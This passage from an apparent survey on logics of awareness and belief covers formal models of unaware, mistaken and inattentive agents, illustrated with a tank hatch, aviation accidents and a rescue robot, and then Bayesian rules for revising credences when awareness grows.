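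One could interpret B in DASL as implicit belief. The agent would then take the closed line for granted without being able to formulate the thought, as in the single-arrow version of the awareness structure. This reading makes the axiom easier to accept but does not help with the diagnosis, because a monitor that sees the hatch open infers the same thing about this agent as about one that has checked the second valve on a faulty display. The monitor might then highlight the label "Line 2: open", which would alert an agent that understands the label, but an agent with no concept of a feed line would also need an explanation.

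### Risks taken knowingly

DASL's rationality axiom also rules out knowingly unsafe actions, because K¬s implies ¬⟨a⟩true. Suppose an operator knows that the tank is not empty but opens the hatch because a colleague is trapped inside. A monitor based on DASL that detected this action would infer that she believed the tank was empty.

A defender of the axiom could define "safe" as "the safest thing to do in the circumstances". The rescuer then satisfies the axiom, because she believes that leaving her colleague inside would be worse. But the monitor can no longer infer much from her actions without information about the dangers she is weighing. Similarly, if the pilot of Air France 447 feared excessive speed, he may have thought that raising the nose was safer, whatever he believed about the flight mode.

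This reply does not cover someone who accepts a risk to save time or money. People do this, and so do some AI agents discussed later, which act despite risks they can state. The reply also does not cover an unsure agent, which might open the hatch because it thinks the tank is probably empty. Without the rationality axiom, we cannot tell from the act alone whether an agent violated a safety precondition because of a false belief, a missing concept, a failure to notice something or a willingness to take the risk.

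### Adding an awareness operator

Suppose that DASL also had the awareness operator A, with explicit belief Xφ defined as Bφ ∧ Aφ. This would distinguish the mistaken agent from the unaware one, but the modeller would have to decide which kind of belief the rationality axiom requires. There are at least three choices:

- Implicit belief, ⟨a⟩true → Bs. The theorem still holds, and A divides the agents it covers into two groups. An agent that is aware of s has an explicit false belief, while one that is unaware of s takes for granted something it cannot formulate.
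- Explicit belief, ⟨a⟩true → Xs. An agent that cannot conceive of the second line can never open the hatch. This is plainly wrong, since unaware agents do have accidents.
- Explicit belief in the agent's own safety condition, ⟨a⟩true → Xs*. Here s* contains only the parts of s that the agent can express.

The last version fits the unaware agent best. The agent's own condition for opening the hatch is p, which is true, so it can act without any false belief about the line. When s is a conjunction, such as p ∧ ¬q, the modeller can construct s* by deleting conjuncts from s. The preconditions in the Air France analysis are also conjunctions, each made up of a flight mode and a list of instrument readings. A more complicated safety precondition, such as "either the tank is empty or the second line is closed", would need another rule.

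With this version, Ahrenbach's theorem gives two possible diagnoses of an unsafe action. Suppose the agent does a when s is false. It explicitly believes s*. If s* is false, the agent is mistaken about something it can conceive of. If s* is true, at least one of the deleted conjuncts must be false, so the agent has overlooked a danger it has no concept of. Both failures can occur together, for example if the tank is not empty and the second line is also open.

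Safety Negative Introspection then no longer prevents accidents. The unaware agent considers w1 and w2 possible and does not know in either world that the line is closed, so by the rule for K it knows that it does not know the full safety precondition. The property holds at w1, but this knowledge is only implicit, so the agent still opens the hatch. To protect the agent, the property would have to require explicit knowledge, and hence awareness of every part of the safety precondition.

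The operator would not let a monitor determine which agents are aware of what. A mistaken agent and an unaware one open the hatch in the same way, so evidence of awareness has to come from elsewhere, such as training records or what the agent says. For Asiana 214, the NTSB suggested simpler systems and better training to reduce this type of error. Training can introduce a pilot to an interaction he has never heard of, which dimming the other instruments cannot do.

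The awareness operator A is also not enough to determine what went wrong on Air France 447. The BEA describes simulator training that included an approach to a stall in alternate law, so the pilot probably had the concepts he needed. If A means having the concepts, he was probably aware of the possibility of alternate law. He may still have believed the aircraft was in Normal Law, or he may not have taken in his colleague's call while alarms were sounding and the aircraft was hard to control.

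## Becoming aware, forgetting and failing to notice

An unaware agent that is asked "Is the second feed line open?" gains a concept but learns nothing about the line. The models so far can describe the agent before or after the question, but most can't represent the asking itself. Dynamic epistemic logics represent such events as operations that turn one model into another, much as DASL treats a pilot's actions.

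Velázquez Quesada (2011), in *Small steps in dynamics of information*, gives an example. You plan to stop at the bank after work to make a payment, but a colleague mentions that you might be able to pay online. You call the bank, find out that you can, and make the transfer. You became aware of the possibility when your colleague mentioned it, and you learned that it was real when you called the bank.

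### Considering, neglecting and observing

Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*, start from Fagin and Halpern's awareness structures and let the awareness sets contain any sentences. They take a sentence to be in the set when the agent has it in mind, which is closer to attention than to having the concepts. For any sentence χ they define three operations:

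- Considering, +χ, adds χ to the agent's awareness set at every world.
- Neglecting, −χ, removes χ from the set at every world.
- Implicit observation, !χ, deletes every world where χ is false. It leaves the awareness sets at the remaining worlds as they were.

An agent can consider or neglect any sentence, but it can observe only true ones. Ordinary conscious observation combines implicit observation with considering, since the agent both rules out worlds and has the fact in mind afterwards.

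Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada use these operations to explain inference. An agent that explicitly believes φ and φ → ψ already believes ψ implicitly, but it has to do something to make that belief explicit. On their account, it has to consider ψ:

X(φ → ψ) → (Xφ → [+ψ]Xψ)

Here [+ψ] means "after the agent considers ψ". The agent is not logically omniscient, but it can reach any particular consequence of its beliefs by considering it.

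This makes inference look too easy, as van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada partly concede. Someone can consider a conclusion that follows from what she knows and still not see that it follows. In Kubono and Tojo's geometry exam, for example, considering the answer doesn't help the student who misses the exterior-angle rule.

### Reduction axioms

A sentence that begins with [+χ] or [!χ] is about the model after the event. Reduction axioms translate it into a sentence about the model before the event. For considering, they include:

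- [+χ]p ↔ p, for any atomic proposition p. Considering something does not change the facts.
- [+χ]Aχ is always true, and [+χ]Aφ ↔ Aφ for any other sentence φ. The agent gains χ and nothing else.
- [+χ]Bφ ↔ B[+χ]φ. The agent implicitly believes φ afterwards if it now implicitly believes that φ will hold afterwards.

The axioms for observation have the same form but add the condition that χ is true. For example, the axiom for belief is [!χ]Bφ ↔ (χ → B[!χ]φ). Other axioms cover "not" and "and". Applying the axioms repeatedly pushes the new operators inwards until they disappear, so every sentence about an updated model is equivalent to some sentence without them. Because the original logic is complete, the extended one is too.

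The axioms can show, for instance, when considering q is enough to produce an explicit belief in q:

1. Xq means Bq ∧ Aq, so [+q]Xq is equivalent to [+q]Bq ∧ [+q]Aq.
2. [+q]Aq is always true, which leaves [+q]Bq.
3. [+q]Bq is equivalent to B[+q]q, and therefore to Bq.

The agent will explicitly believe q after considering it exactly when it already believes q implicitly. (Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada define explicit knowledge slightly differently, as K(φ ∧ Aφ), but for knowledge the two definitions agree if agents know what they are aware of.)

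Their earlier work treated explicit knowledge as a separate ingredient of the model, which caused problems when an observation falsified something the agent explicitly knew. Someone may explicitly know that she does not know whether the valve is open, and then look at the valve. To avoid such cases, they had to restrict the earlier logic to knowledge of plain facts. Defining explicit knowledge in terms of awareness and implicit knowledge handles these cases automatically.

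An agent that neglects q loses its explicit belief in q but keeps the implicit one, so a reminder immediately restores the explicit belief. This fits the hurried operator who overlooks the second valve, but not an operator who remembers the valve and has forgotten whether she closed it. She has lost information, so the model would have to let her consider more worlds than before, which none of the three operations does.

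### Adding a concept

Adding a single sentence to the awareness set is not enough for an agent with no concept of a feed line. If awareness sets are unrestricted, the agent could consider q without considering ¬q. It could even consider and explicitly believe "I do not have q in mind" while not having q in mind.

Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge, awareness, and bisimulation*, avoid this by giving each agent a set of atomic propositions at each world. An agent that gains q can then form every sentence that combines q with the rest of its vocabulary. To represent changes, they use epistemic awareness action models, which extend the kind of event model found in DASL. Each event has:

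- a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen;
- for each agent, a set of atomic propositions it becomes aware of and a set it becomes unaware of;
- postconditions, which specify how the event changes the facts.

As in DASL, each world in the new model pairs an old world with an event. An agent's vocabulary in the new world is its old vocabulary, plus whatever the event adds and minus whatever the event removes. One event can therefore change both what an agent is aware of and what it knows, and these changes can differ between agents.

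In the hatch example, the unaware agent starts at w1, with arrows to w1 and w2. Asking the question and explaining what a feed line is can be modelled as a single event that has no precondition and adds q to the agent's vocabulary. Finding out that the line is open is an event that has precondition q and doesn't change the vocabulary.

| Stage | Worlds it considers possible | Vocabulary | Attitude to the second line |
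|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | w1, w2 | p | has no conception of it |
| After it becomes aware of q | w1, w2 | p, q | is unsure whether it is open |
| After it learns q | w1 | p, q | explicitly believes it is open |

Becoming aware of q should be enough to stop the agent, even if it learns nothing new about the tank or the line. Under the version of DASL's rationality axiom that best fits unaware agents, an agent acts only if it explicitly believes the parts of the safety precondition it can express. At the start, the only part it can express is p, which it believes. Once it becomes aware of q, it can express the whole precondition, p ∧ ¬q, which it does not believe, so it leaves the hatch shut.

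If the events happen in the opposite order, the agent first comes to believe implicitly that the line is open but still has no explicit belief about it. This is the position of the operator whose temperature gauge reads differently when the line is open. He has the information, but he will open the hatch unless someone first explains what a feed line is. Both orders lead to the same final model, but only in this one can an accident happen between the two events. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also define a single event that combines the two, the public announcement of a "novel issue". A label that explained the second line and warned that it was open could have this effect.

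### When a new concept produces a false belief

The outcome is different in the other version of the hatch example, where the agent has a single arrow from w1 to w2. Once this agent becomes aware of q, it explicitly but falsely believes that the second line is closed, so it still opens the hatch.

Telling this agent that the line is open deletes w2, the only world it considered possible. The agent then has no arrows left, so in the model it believes everything, including contradictions. A real agent would presumably just change its mind. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada consider it urgent to combine their operations with logics of belief revision, which rank worlds by plausibility and so can give an agent other worlds to fall back on.

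The two versions are also relevant to the dispute about implicit belief. According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, an agent implicitly knows φ exactly when it would explicitly know φ after becoming aware of the atomic propositions in φ. The economist in Belardinelli and Schipper's dialogue objected that any question meant to test for implicit knowledge makes the agent aware, but on this definition the test requires making the agent aware.

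They state this equivalence without restriction, but it fails for some sentences about awareness itself. An agent that is unaware of q implicitly believes that it is unaware of q. Becoming aware of q makes that belief false, so the agent cannot come to hold it explicitly by becoming aware of q. For ordinary facts, the equivalence supports the reply that Schipper rejected, that implicit knowledge is what an agent would know if it were aware.

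But it does not answer his objection that becoming aware changes an agent's state of mind. The equivalence holds because the modeller has defined becoming aware as an event that leaves the arrows unchanged, which may not be true of real agents. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), becoming aware can lead to a new model with different worlds. In one of its examples, an agent becomes aware of one proposition and thereby implicitly learns that another is true, without being told.

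### Private changes and hidden ones

In the simplest models, every change of awareness is public. If one agent considers p, everyone else implicitly learns that she has, which is odd because considering happens in her head. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada therefore introduce private considering, which has two possible events. In one, the agent considers p, and in the other, nothing happens. The agent knows which event took place, but everyone else believes that nothing happened.

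The engineer at the hatch, for example, knew that the operator was unaware of the second line. If the operator reads about the line in a manual while she is away, he becomes aware of it, but she still believes that he is unaware, so what she knew is now a false belief. Because of such cases, van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada reinterpret K as belief when several agents are involved.

They also describe events that are hidden from the agent they happen to. After unconsciously neglecting p, an agent does not have p in mind but implicitly believes that she does. For example, an operator might go through a mental list of valves, leave one out and believe that her list is complete. In the model, her awareness set in the actual world is smaller than in the worlds she considers possible, so she does not know what she is aware of. This kind of forgetting breaks one of the two usual restrictions on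 awareness sets. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also let an agent become unaware of a proposition, but they mean "conscious abstraction" rather than a gradual fading out.

### The robot and the doctor

An agent can also fail to notice an event as it happens. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted basketball passes, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through the players. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) represents such failures with attention atoms, where h_a p means that agent a is paying attention to whether p.

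An event in their models reveals several facts at once, and each agent takes in only the facts she attends to. Two principles determine the arrows between events:

- Attentiveness. An agent who attends to p learns the truth about p and learns that she was attending to it.
- Inertia. An agent who does not attend to p learns nothing about it and keeps whatever beliefs she had.

In their example, Ann watches the video for the first time, alongside Bob, who has seen it before. She believes she is paying attention to everything. Under these principles, she learns that there were fifteen passes and remains unsure whether there was a gorilla. She also wrongly concludes that Bob is unsure too.

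But psychologists have found that people who do not notice an event often believe it did not happen. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore replace Inertia with a principle called Defaulting. Each agent has a default for each proposition, which may be to believe it is true, to believe it is false, or to keep her earlier beliefs. For example, a viewer might assume by default that the players were wearing shoes. Ann's default is that there is no gorilla, so she ends up believing there was none.

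To apply this to rescue work, Belardinelli and Bolander replace the passes with an injured victim and the gorilla with a fire. A doctor is treating the victim, with a robot standing by to assist, when fire breaks out. She is absorbed in her work and does not notice. The robot does, and it correctly believes that she believes there is no fire. In symbols, where g means that fire has broken out, a is the doctor and b is the robot:

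g ∧ B_b B_a ¬g

Belardinelli and Bolander conclude that a proactive robot should tell the doctor about the fire, because her false belief could lead to catastrophe. She knows what a fire is, so shouting "Fire!" is enough. DASL's monitor, by contrast, could not infer anything about her beliefs until she did something unsafe.

To reach its conclusion, the robot has to know that the doctor is attending only to the victim, and it has to know her default. The modeller supplies both pieces of information, the second by making every agent's defaults common knowledge. The default matters less for what the robot should do, since a doctor with no belief about the fire would need a warning just as much. But a mistake about her attention could be fatal, because a robot that wrongly believed she was watching for fire would conclude that she had seen this one and would not warn her. Belardinelli and Bolander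 cite Rineke Verbrugge's similar warning that robots in a rescue team may be dangerous if they are too optimistic about how their human colleagues reason.

Defaults also have to be consistent with what an agent already believes. Suppose the doctor believed there was a fire before she turned to the victim. If she then fails to notice the flames and her default is "no fire", she considers no world possible, like the agent with the single arrow.

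The same kind of model can represent the possibility that the Air France 447 pilot understood alternate law but did not take in his colleague's call. If he assumed normal law by default, he would have had the false belief that Ahrenbach attributes to him. We cannot determine from the model whether he heard the call.

### Attending to what others say and think

Attention atoms cover only atomic propositions, so they can represent a hiring committee member who reads only the research parts of each CV, but not one who listens to what one candidate says about a research topic and ignores what another says about the same topic.

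*A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) lets agents attend to any sentence, including sentences about what other people believe or attend to. In its running example, Ann is about to review an applicant's CV, and her lab uses an AI agent to look for biases in her attention. She will concentrate on the applicant's publications and overlook contributions to diversity, though she believes she will attend to everything. The AI agent knows that she overestimates her attention, but not which parts of the CV she favours.

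Size is a serious problem for such models. Even in a 2016 model by Bolander and others, where an agent attends either to everything or to nothing, the number of events grows exponentially with the number of agents, reaching 2,049 for ten agents. Belardinelli and colleagues reduce the number of events by attaching conditions to the arrows. For example, an arrow from an event that reveals both p and q to one that reveals only p applies to any agent who is attending to p but not to q. A few events with conditional arrows can replace a separate event for every combination of attentive and inattentive agents.

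They also formally distinguish attention from awareness. Attention limits what an agent learns from an event without changing her existing beliefs, whereas awareness limits which of her beliefs are explicit. The doctor who misses the fire can still have explicit beliefs about fires in general, which an agent with no concept of fire cannot have.

### What one agent thinks another is aware of

Kubono, Racharak and Tojo (2023), in *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning*, consider agents with different vocabularies, unlike the doctor and the robot, who both know what a fire is. In their example, two convenience store owners are each deciding whether to open a new branch when poor harvests have made products expensive. Owner a is aware of a new supply route that would halve the price, but does not realise that owner b has never conceived of it. In the model, each owner can know the other's plan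 only in worlds where the route exists.

If the route exists and b is going to expand, a knows b's plan. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, b also counts as explicitly knowing that a knows, because b has the vocabulary to think about the plan and a knows the plan in every state b's arrows lead to. But b cannot conceive of the route, which is the only way a could find out.

Kubono and colleagues correct this by giving every agent a set of atomic propositions for each agent, including itself. For example, b has one set for what b is aware of and another for what a is aware of, both from b's viewpoint. An agent can only attribute to others propositions that it can conceive of itself. Two worlds that differ only in propositions outside the relevant set are indistinguishable from that viewpoint, as in Kubono and Tojo's later treatment of the geometry exam. Owner b therefore cannot distinguish the actual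 world from one without the route, where a does not know b's plan, so b now concludes that a does not know the plan.

This conclusion is false, and b reaches it because b lacks a concept. Holliday's investor also has a false belief that seems to depend on a concept he lacks, but the modeller has to specify that belief separately, whereas b's belief follows from the arrows and b's vocabulary. Kubono and colleagues call b's belief knowledge from b's viewpoint, although an observer who can conceive of the route would see it as a mistake.

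Owner a wrongly believes that b is aware of the route, and this kind of mistake can be dangerous too. Suppose the engineer at the hatch wrongly believes that the operator is aware of the second line. If she sees him open the hatch, she may conclude that he has checked the line and found it closed, and she may come to believe that it is closed. Inferring in DASL that an unaware agent believes the line is closed is much the same error.

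### Being aware that someone is there

An agent may also need to be aware of another agent. A self-driving car, for example, must give way if it is aware of a vehicle approaching on the other road. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2025) uses an example to distinguish two forms of this awareness. Ann has ordered a self-driving taxi and received a message that it has arrived. The taxi is round the corner, out of her sight, and the car in front of her is an unmarked police vehicle. As far as she knows, that car could be her taxi.

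- Ann is aware de re of someone with a certain property if some agent actually has the property and is present in every world she considers possible. She is aware of the police vehicle in this sense, because the car is there whether or not she knows what it is.
- Ann is aware de dicto of someone with the property if every world she considers possible contains an agent that has it, even if it is not the same agent each time. She is aware of the taxi in this sense, because she knows that it is somewhere nearby.

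Vehicles count as agents here. Ann is not aware of the police vehicle de dicto, because one of the worlds she considers possible has no police vehicle. She is not aware of the taxi de re either, because the vehicle round the corner does not exist in that world.

De re and de dicto awareness obey different axioms. An agent that is aware de dicto of someone with a property knows that it has this awareness, but an agent with de re awareness need not. Ann, for example, is aware de re of a police vehicle but does not know that she is looking at one. De re awareness of "a police vehicle or a taxi" is always de re awareness of one or the other, because the object in view must be one of them. But an agent may be aware de dicto that one of the two is nearby without being aware de dicto of either.

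The difference could matter to an operator at the hatch if a colleague is inside the tank. If he sees a dim figure through a window but thinks it may be a cleaning robot, he is aware of her de re. If he has only read in a log that someone is in the tank, he is aware of her de dicto. The log entry gives him a stronger reason to keep the hatch shut, but seeing the figure would be more useful in a rescue.

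Unlike most of the literature, Naumov and Pavlova deliberately treat awareness as a form of knowledge. Ann lacks information about the cars, but she can conceive of a police vehicle. In the terminology of the hatch example, she is uncertain rather than unaware. The logic also has no operators for events, so it cannot represent what she learns if she walks round the corner.

### Can an agent decide to become aware?

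In van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada's logic, an agent can consider any sentence at any time. This is reasonable if the agent already understands the sentence, as when an operator decides to go through her checklist or a mathematician decides to think about a conjecture. But the unaware agent at the hatch cannot decide to consider q, because it would need to have q in mind to choose it.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define an agent as aware of an event only if it is aware of every atomic proposition the event involves, including any that the event would add to its vocabulary. An agent unaware of q therefore cannot think about or plan becoming aware of q in particular. The concept has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a colleague's question, a manual or an accident. The logics describe the effects of becoming aware of q but don't explain what would cause it.

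Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that for any two finite models, some event turns the first into the second, apart from differences that their language cannot express. The first step of the proof is to announce a sentence that describes the actual world in enough detail to delete all the others. An event with the structure of the desired model then rebuilds everything, including the facts. They describe this result as both very strong and very weak. The framework can represent any finite change of knowledge or awareness, but in practice only certain events are available, and the modeller has to decide which.

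The logics also do not determine what an agent should do with a new concept. The robot's model implies that the doctor has a false belief, but it does not weigh the fire against the harm of interrupting her treatment. At the hatch, an agent that has just become aware of the second line considers w1 and w2 possible. A cautious agent will check the valve first, while a less cautious one might open the hatch if it thought the line was probably closed. The agent had no probability for an open line before the question, and the arrows do not provide one.

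## How degrees of belief should change when awareness grows

Once someone explains the second feed line to the agent at the hatch, the agent can ask how likely the line is to be open, but it can't work out the answer from its earlier beliefs. It may also have to reconsider how likely the tank is to be empty, which it thought it had settled. Philosophers and economists disagree about how far an agent's old degrees of belief, or credences, should determine its new ones.

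### Why conditioning is not enough

Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, and they have one main rule for changing them. An agent that learns E should adopt its old probabilities conditional on E:

P⁺(X) = P(X | E) = P(X ∧ E) / P(E)

P is the agent's probability before learning E, and P⁺ is its probability afterwards. The rule discards the states where E is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. It applies only if X and E already had probabilities. The agent at the hatch had no probability for q, so P(q ∧ E) is undefined for any E.

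Treating q as if it had probability zero before the agent became aware of it would confuse unawareness with certainty and prevent the agent from ever learning q by conditioning. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022) gives the short proof. Since q ∧ E implies q, it cannot be more probable than q, so P(q | E) is zero for every E the agent could learn. A physicist who gave general relativity probability zero when Einstein proposed it could never come to believe it by conditioning.

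Another idea is to reserve some probability for a "catch-all", meaning "none of the above". But an agent can hardly say how much to reserve, or how likely its evidence would be if some unknown theory were true. Romanovskiy argues that a catch-all works only if the agent assigns neither number, and that nothing obliges an agent to include one. By contrast, de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the usual case against orthodox Bayesianism, which rests on the supposed defects of catch-alls. On her view, the orthodox theory can treat awareness growth as an increase in the agent's ability to discern possibilities.

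Most of the debate distinguishes two kinds of awareness growth. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, explains them with the philosopher Richard Bradley's example of tomorrow's weather. You think it will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If you then think of humidity, each possibility divides in two, which is a refinement. If you instead think of mist, which is incompatible with the other four kinds of weather, you add new possibilities, which is an expansion. Bradley advises keeping the old credences after a refinement and scaling them all down in proportion after an expansion. In both cases, the ratios between the old credences stay the same.

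### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive this pattern from assumptions about how an agent chooses. They object that conditioning can only shrink the set of possibilities an agent considers, whereas in history that set has often grown. Columbus, for example, could not have listed a new continent among the possible outcomes of his voyage. Such a discovery shows that the agent's old model was incomplete, but they think the model can still guide the agent's choices.

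They construct the states from the acts and consequences the agent is aware of. A state assigns one consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, and each old state has become a pair of new ones. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, applies to any two old states s and t that the agent considered possible:

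P(s) / P(t) = P⁺(s) / P⁺(t)

(After the agent discovers a new act, s and t on the right stand for the groups of new states that replace them.) If s and t had probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent gives a new state probability 0.2, the probabilities of s and t fall to 0.48 and 0.32. If the agent later learns that the new state is not the actual one, conditioning on this restores 0.6 and 0.4.

The agent is assumed to maximise expected utility at every level of awareness. One axiom requires its ranking of lotteries over familiar consequences to stay the same. Another applies when the agent becomes aware of new consequences, and so of new states. If two acts have the same result as each other in each new state, the agent must rank them as it did before. Suppose it was indifferent between a bet worth 2 units of utility if s is the actual state and a bet worth 3 if t is, with both worth nothing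 otherwise. Both bets are worth nothing in the new states, so it must still be indifferent, and s must still be one and a half times as probable as t. A similar axiom covers new acts.

Karni and Vierø apply the same rule to states that the agent could conceive of but had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Karni and Vierø classify the doctors as having the relevant acts and consequences in mind but wrongly excluding a link between them, so in the terms of the hatch example they were mistaken rather than unaware. Under the ratio rule, both kinds of agent should therefore revise their beliefs in the same way once they discover their error.

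The rule does not determine the probability of the new states. Karni and Vierø reply, fairly, that ordinary Bayesianism does not determine an agent's prior either. But the decision about the hatch depends on these probabilities. The rule fixes the probability that the tank is empty, but not how the agent should divide it between w1, where opening the hatch is unsafe, and w2, where it is safe. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later relax the theory in another way, by letting the discovery of a new consequence rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

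### The tenant and the coin

Bradley applies the ratio rule to propositions in general, and Mahtani gives a simple counterexample. You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal probabilities, so the rule requires them to stay equal, which leaves a probability of zero that the other tenant is singing.

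Restricting the rule to incompatible propositions does not help. The singer is either the landlord or a tenant, so each of these possibilities keeps its probability of 0.5. Bob must remain as probable as the landlord, so he also stays at 0.5, and the other tenant again gets zero.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, also reject the unrestricted rule. Their counterexamples are of a different sort, and they respond by requiring the growth in awareness to be "evidentially irrelevant" to the two propositions being compared. Let N be the disjunction of all the newly conceived propositions. According to Mahtani, the growth is irrelevant to A versus B if either of these conditions holds:

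- N is incompatible with both A and B.
- Given N, the new probabilities of A and B have the same ratio as their old probabilities.

The restriction allows for cases where becoming aware of something is evidence about something else. *Dynamic Awareness*, a paper by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont, gives the example of an agent who is fairly sure that he has thought of everything, sees someone behave oddly and concludes that she is irrational. When he becomes aware of something he had missed, he thinks it more likely that she had a good reason. The operator at the hatch might similarly have wondered why the engineer kept walking round to the back of the tank.

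The restricted rule gives a sensible answer about the shower. The landlord and Bob must remain equally likely to be the singer, since neither is the other tenant, but the probability that a tenant is singing can rise. Each of the three possible singers can now have a probability of one third.

In Mahtani's revised example, you are about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead of a lion. Heads and lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so under the restricted rule their probabilities must stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads and lion each fall to 0.45. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and only lion should fall, to 0.4.

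The two stories have the same logical structure and the same starting probabilities, so a rule that uses only these must treat them alike. Mahtani concludes that no restriction of the ratio rule will work. A better theory would have to account for the agent's dispositional attitudes towards propositions it is not yet aware of.

A defender of Karni and Vierø could point out that their theorem is about states. If the old states are heads and tails, Stonehenge refines tails and leaves heads alone. If the old states are landlord and Bob, the other tenant is an added state. The theorem then gives the right answer in both cases. However, "tails" and "lion" described the same state before the discovery, and the modeller gets the right answer only by choosing "tails". Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from Mahtani's cases. He separates revising awareness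 from extending belief, and argues that the cases show the need for a theory of awareness revision before anyone can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism.

Romanovskiy has his own counterexamples to the ratio rule, but he still thinks it can form part of a general procedure. The rule makes the smallest change that the discovery requires, as conditioning does for new evidence.

### What the usual arguments support

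In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) examines whether six Bayesian arguments for conditioning also settle how to respond to new possibilities. The arguments form three pairs, each with a practical version about the results of one's choices and an epistemic version about the accuracy of one's credences.

| Idea behind the arguments | Result when awareness grows |
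|---|---|
| A plan for changing credences should have the highest expected utility | No constraint |
| Old and new credences together should not guarantee a loss, in money or accuracy | Old credences must be an average of the possible new ones |
| New credences should be the best ones by the standard of the old | Refinement: keep the old credences. Expansion: no constraint |

To calculate the expected utility of a plan, an agent needs states that specify what it will learn. Its states can specify which evidence it will receive, but not how its awareness will grow, because the agent would become aware of the new possibilities by describing them. It therefore cannot calculate the expected utility of a plan for responding to growth in its awareness.

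The averaging requirement is too weak to matter. Suppose you have credence 0.5 that your friend Jan is on the left. You may jump to 0.9 when you hear of a new political category, provided that another discovery would have taken you to 0.1. Pettigrew notes that, for any jump, someone assessing you afterwards can find a plan that balances it in this way.

On the remaining, stricter idea, you should keep your old credences after a refinement because, judged by those credences, they are still the best available. After an expansion, you cannot use them to judge any credences, because the old possibilities no longer cover every case. But you do have some reason to change them. Suppose you give a credence of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You will then pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each possibility, that return £3 if they win. Once you realise that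 she may be a leftist, you can see that together these bets might lose you £3 and could never make you a profit.

Pettigrew thinks that requiring you to keep your old credences after a refinement is too strict. Suppose you lack information about Jan's politics, so you divide your credence equally among three positions, one of which is liberal. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might now reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, which raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from one third to a half. The example also counts against Karni and Vierø's version of the ratio rule. It is less persuasive than Mahtani's example, because it makes the answer depend on how finely someone chooses to classify liberals. With ten kinds of liberal, the same reasoning would make you five-sixths sure that Jan is one.

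His more general point, which does not depend on the example, is that old credences guide an agent only while it continues to see the world through them, and that becoming aware of a new possibility may lead it to question them. He thinks this typically happens when the agent realises that it would have started with different credences had it known of the possibility. Hearing of leftists may make you question your credences about Jan, but not those about how many white rhinos survive. He offers this as a description, because he thinks no norm determines when an agent should stop being guided by its old credences. (An agent that has already committed itself to a plan may have less freedom to abandon them.) If he is right, two agents with the same evidence and history could reasonably end up with different credences about the tank after learning of the second line.

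### Suspecting that something is missing

So far the agent has had no idea that it might be missing anything. Martha, the card player who suspected that there might be rules she had never heard of, is in a different position. In a paper of 2013, Halpern and Leandro Rêgo supplied the quantifiers that a logic needs to express her suspicion. Halpern and Piermont build on that paper in *Dynamic Awareness*. With A for awareness and X for explicit belief, the formula

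X(∃x ¬A(x))

means that the agent explicitly believes there is a sentence it is unaware of. The variable x ranges only over sentences without quantifiers. Otherwise the truth of "every sentence is true" would depend partly on itself.

Martha is unsure whether there is such a sentence, so she believes neither the formula inside the brackets nor its negation. To represent this, Halpern and Rêgo let the vocabulary vary from state to state. In some of the states she considers possible, the vocabulary contains nothing beyond her own, while in others it contains more.

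The extra vocabulary cannot contain the real proposition, because the agent has no conception of it. Halpern and Piermont therefore use shadow propositions, which are placeholders for whatever the agent may be missing. A shadow proposition is true or false in a state, but the agent cannot say what it means. In the version of *Dynamic Awareness* that states the condition on possible states most fully, every state an agent considers possible contains all the propositions the agent is aware of, perhaps some shadow propositions, and nothing else.

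The actual state at the hatch contains the real proposition q, so the unaware agent's arrows cannot reach it. This does not necessarily mean that the agent has a false belief, as it would in an ordinary model of arrows, because the agent's own states may just be less detailed than the actual one.

### Replacing a shadow

Suppose that the agent at the hatch suspects it may be missing something. It also thinks that if it is, the tank is less likely to be empty. It considers three states possible:

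| State | Tank | Shadow proposition | Probability before | Probability after becoming aware of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | empty | none | 0.6 | 0 |
| u2 | empty | x | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| u3 | not empty | x | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Under Halpern and Piermont's transition rule, three things happen when it becomes aware of q:

1. The agent keeps only the states consistent with the discovery, which are those with at least as many shadow propositions as there are new atomic propositions. It discards u1, where there was nothing to discover.
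2. It conditions on the states it has kept. Their total probability is 0.4, so u2 rises to 0.3/0.4 and u3 to 0.1/0.4.
3. It replaces shadows with real propositions. A replacement scheme pairs each new proposition with a different shadow, and the new proposition takes over the truth value of its shadow. Here q replaces x.

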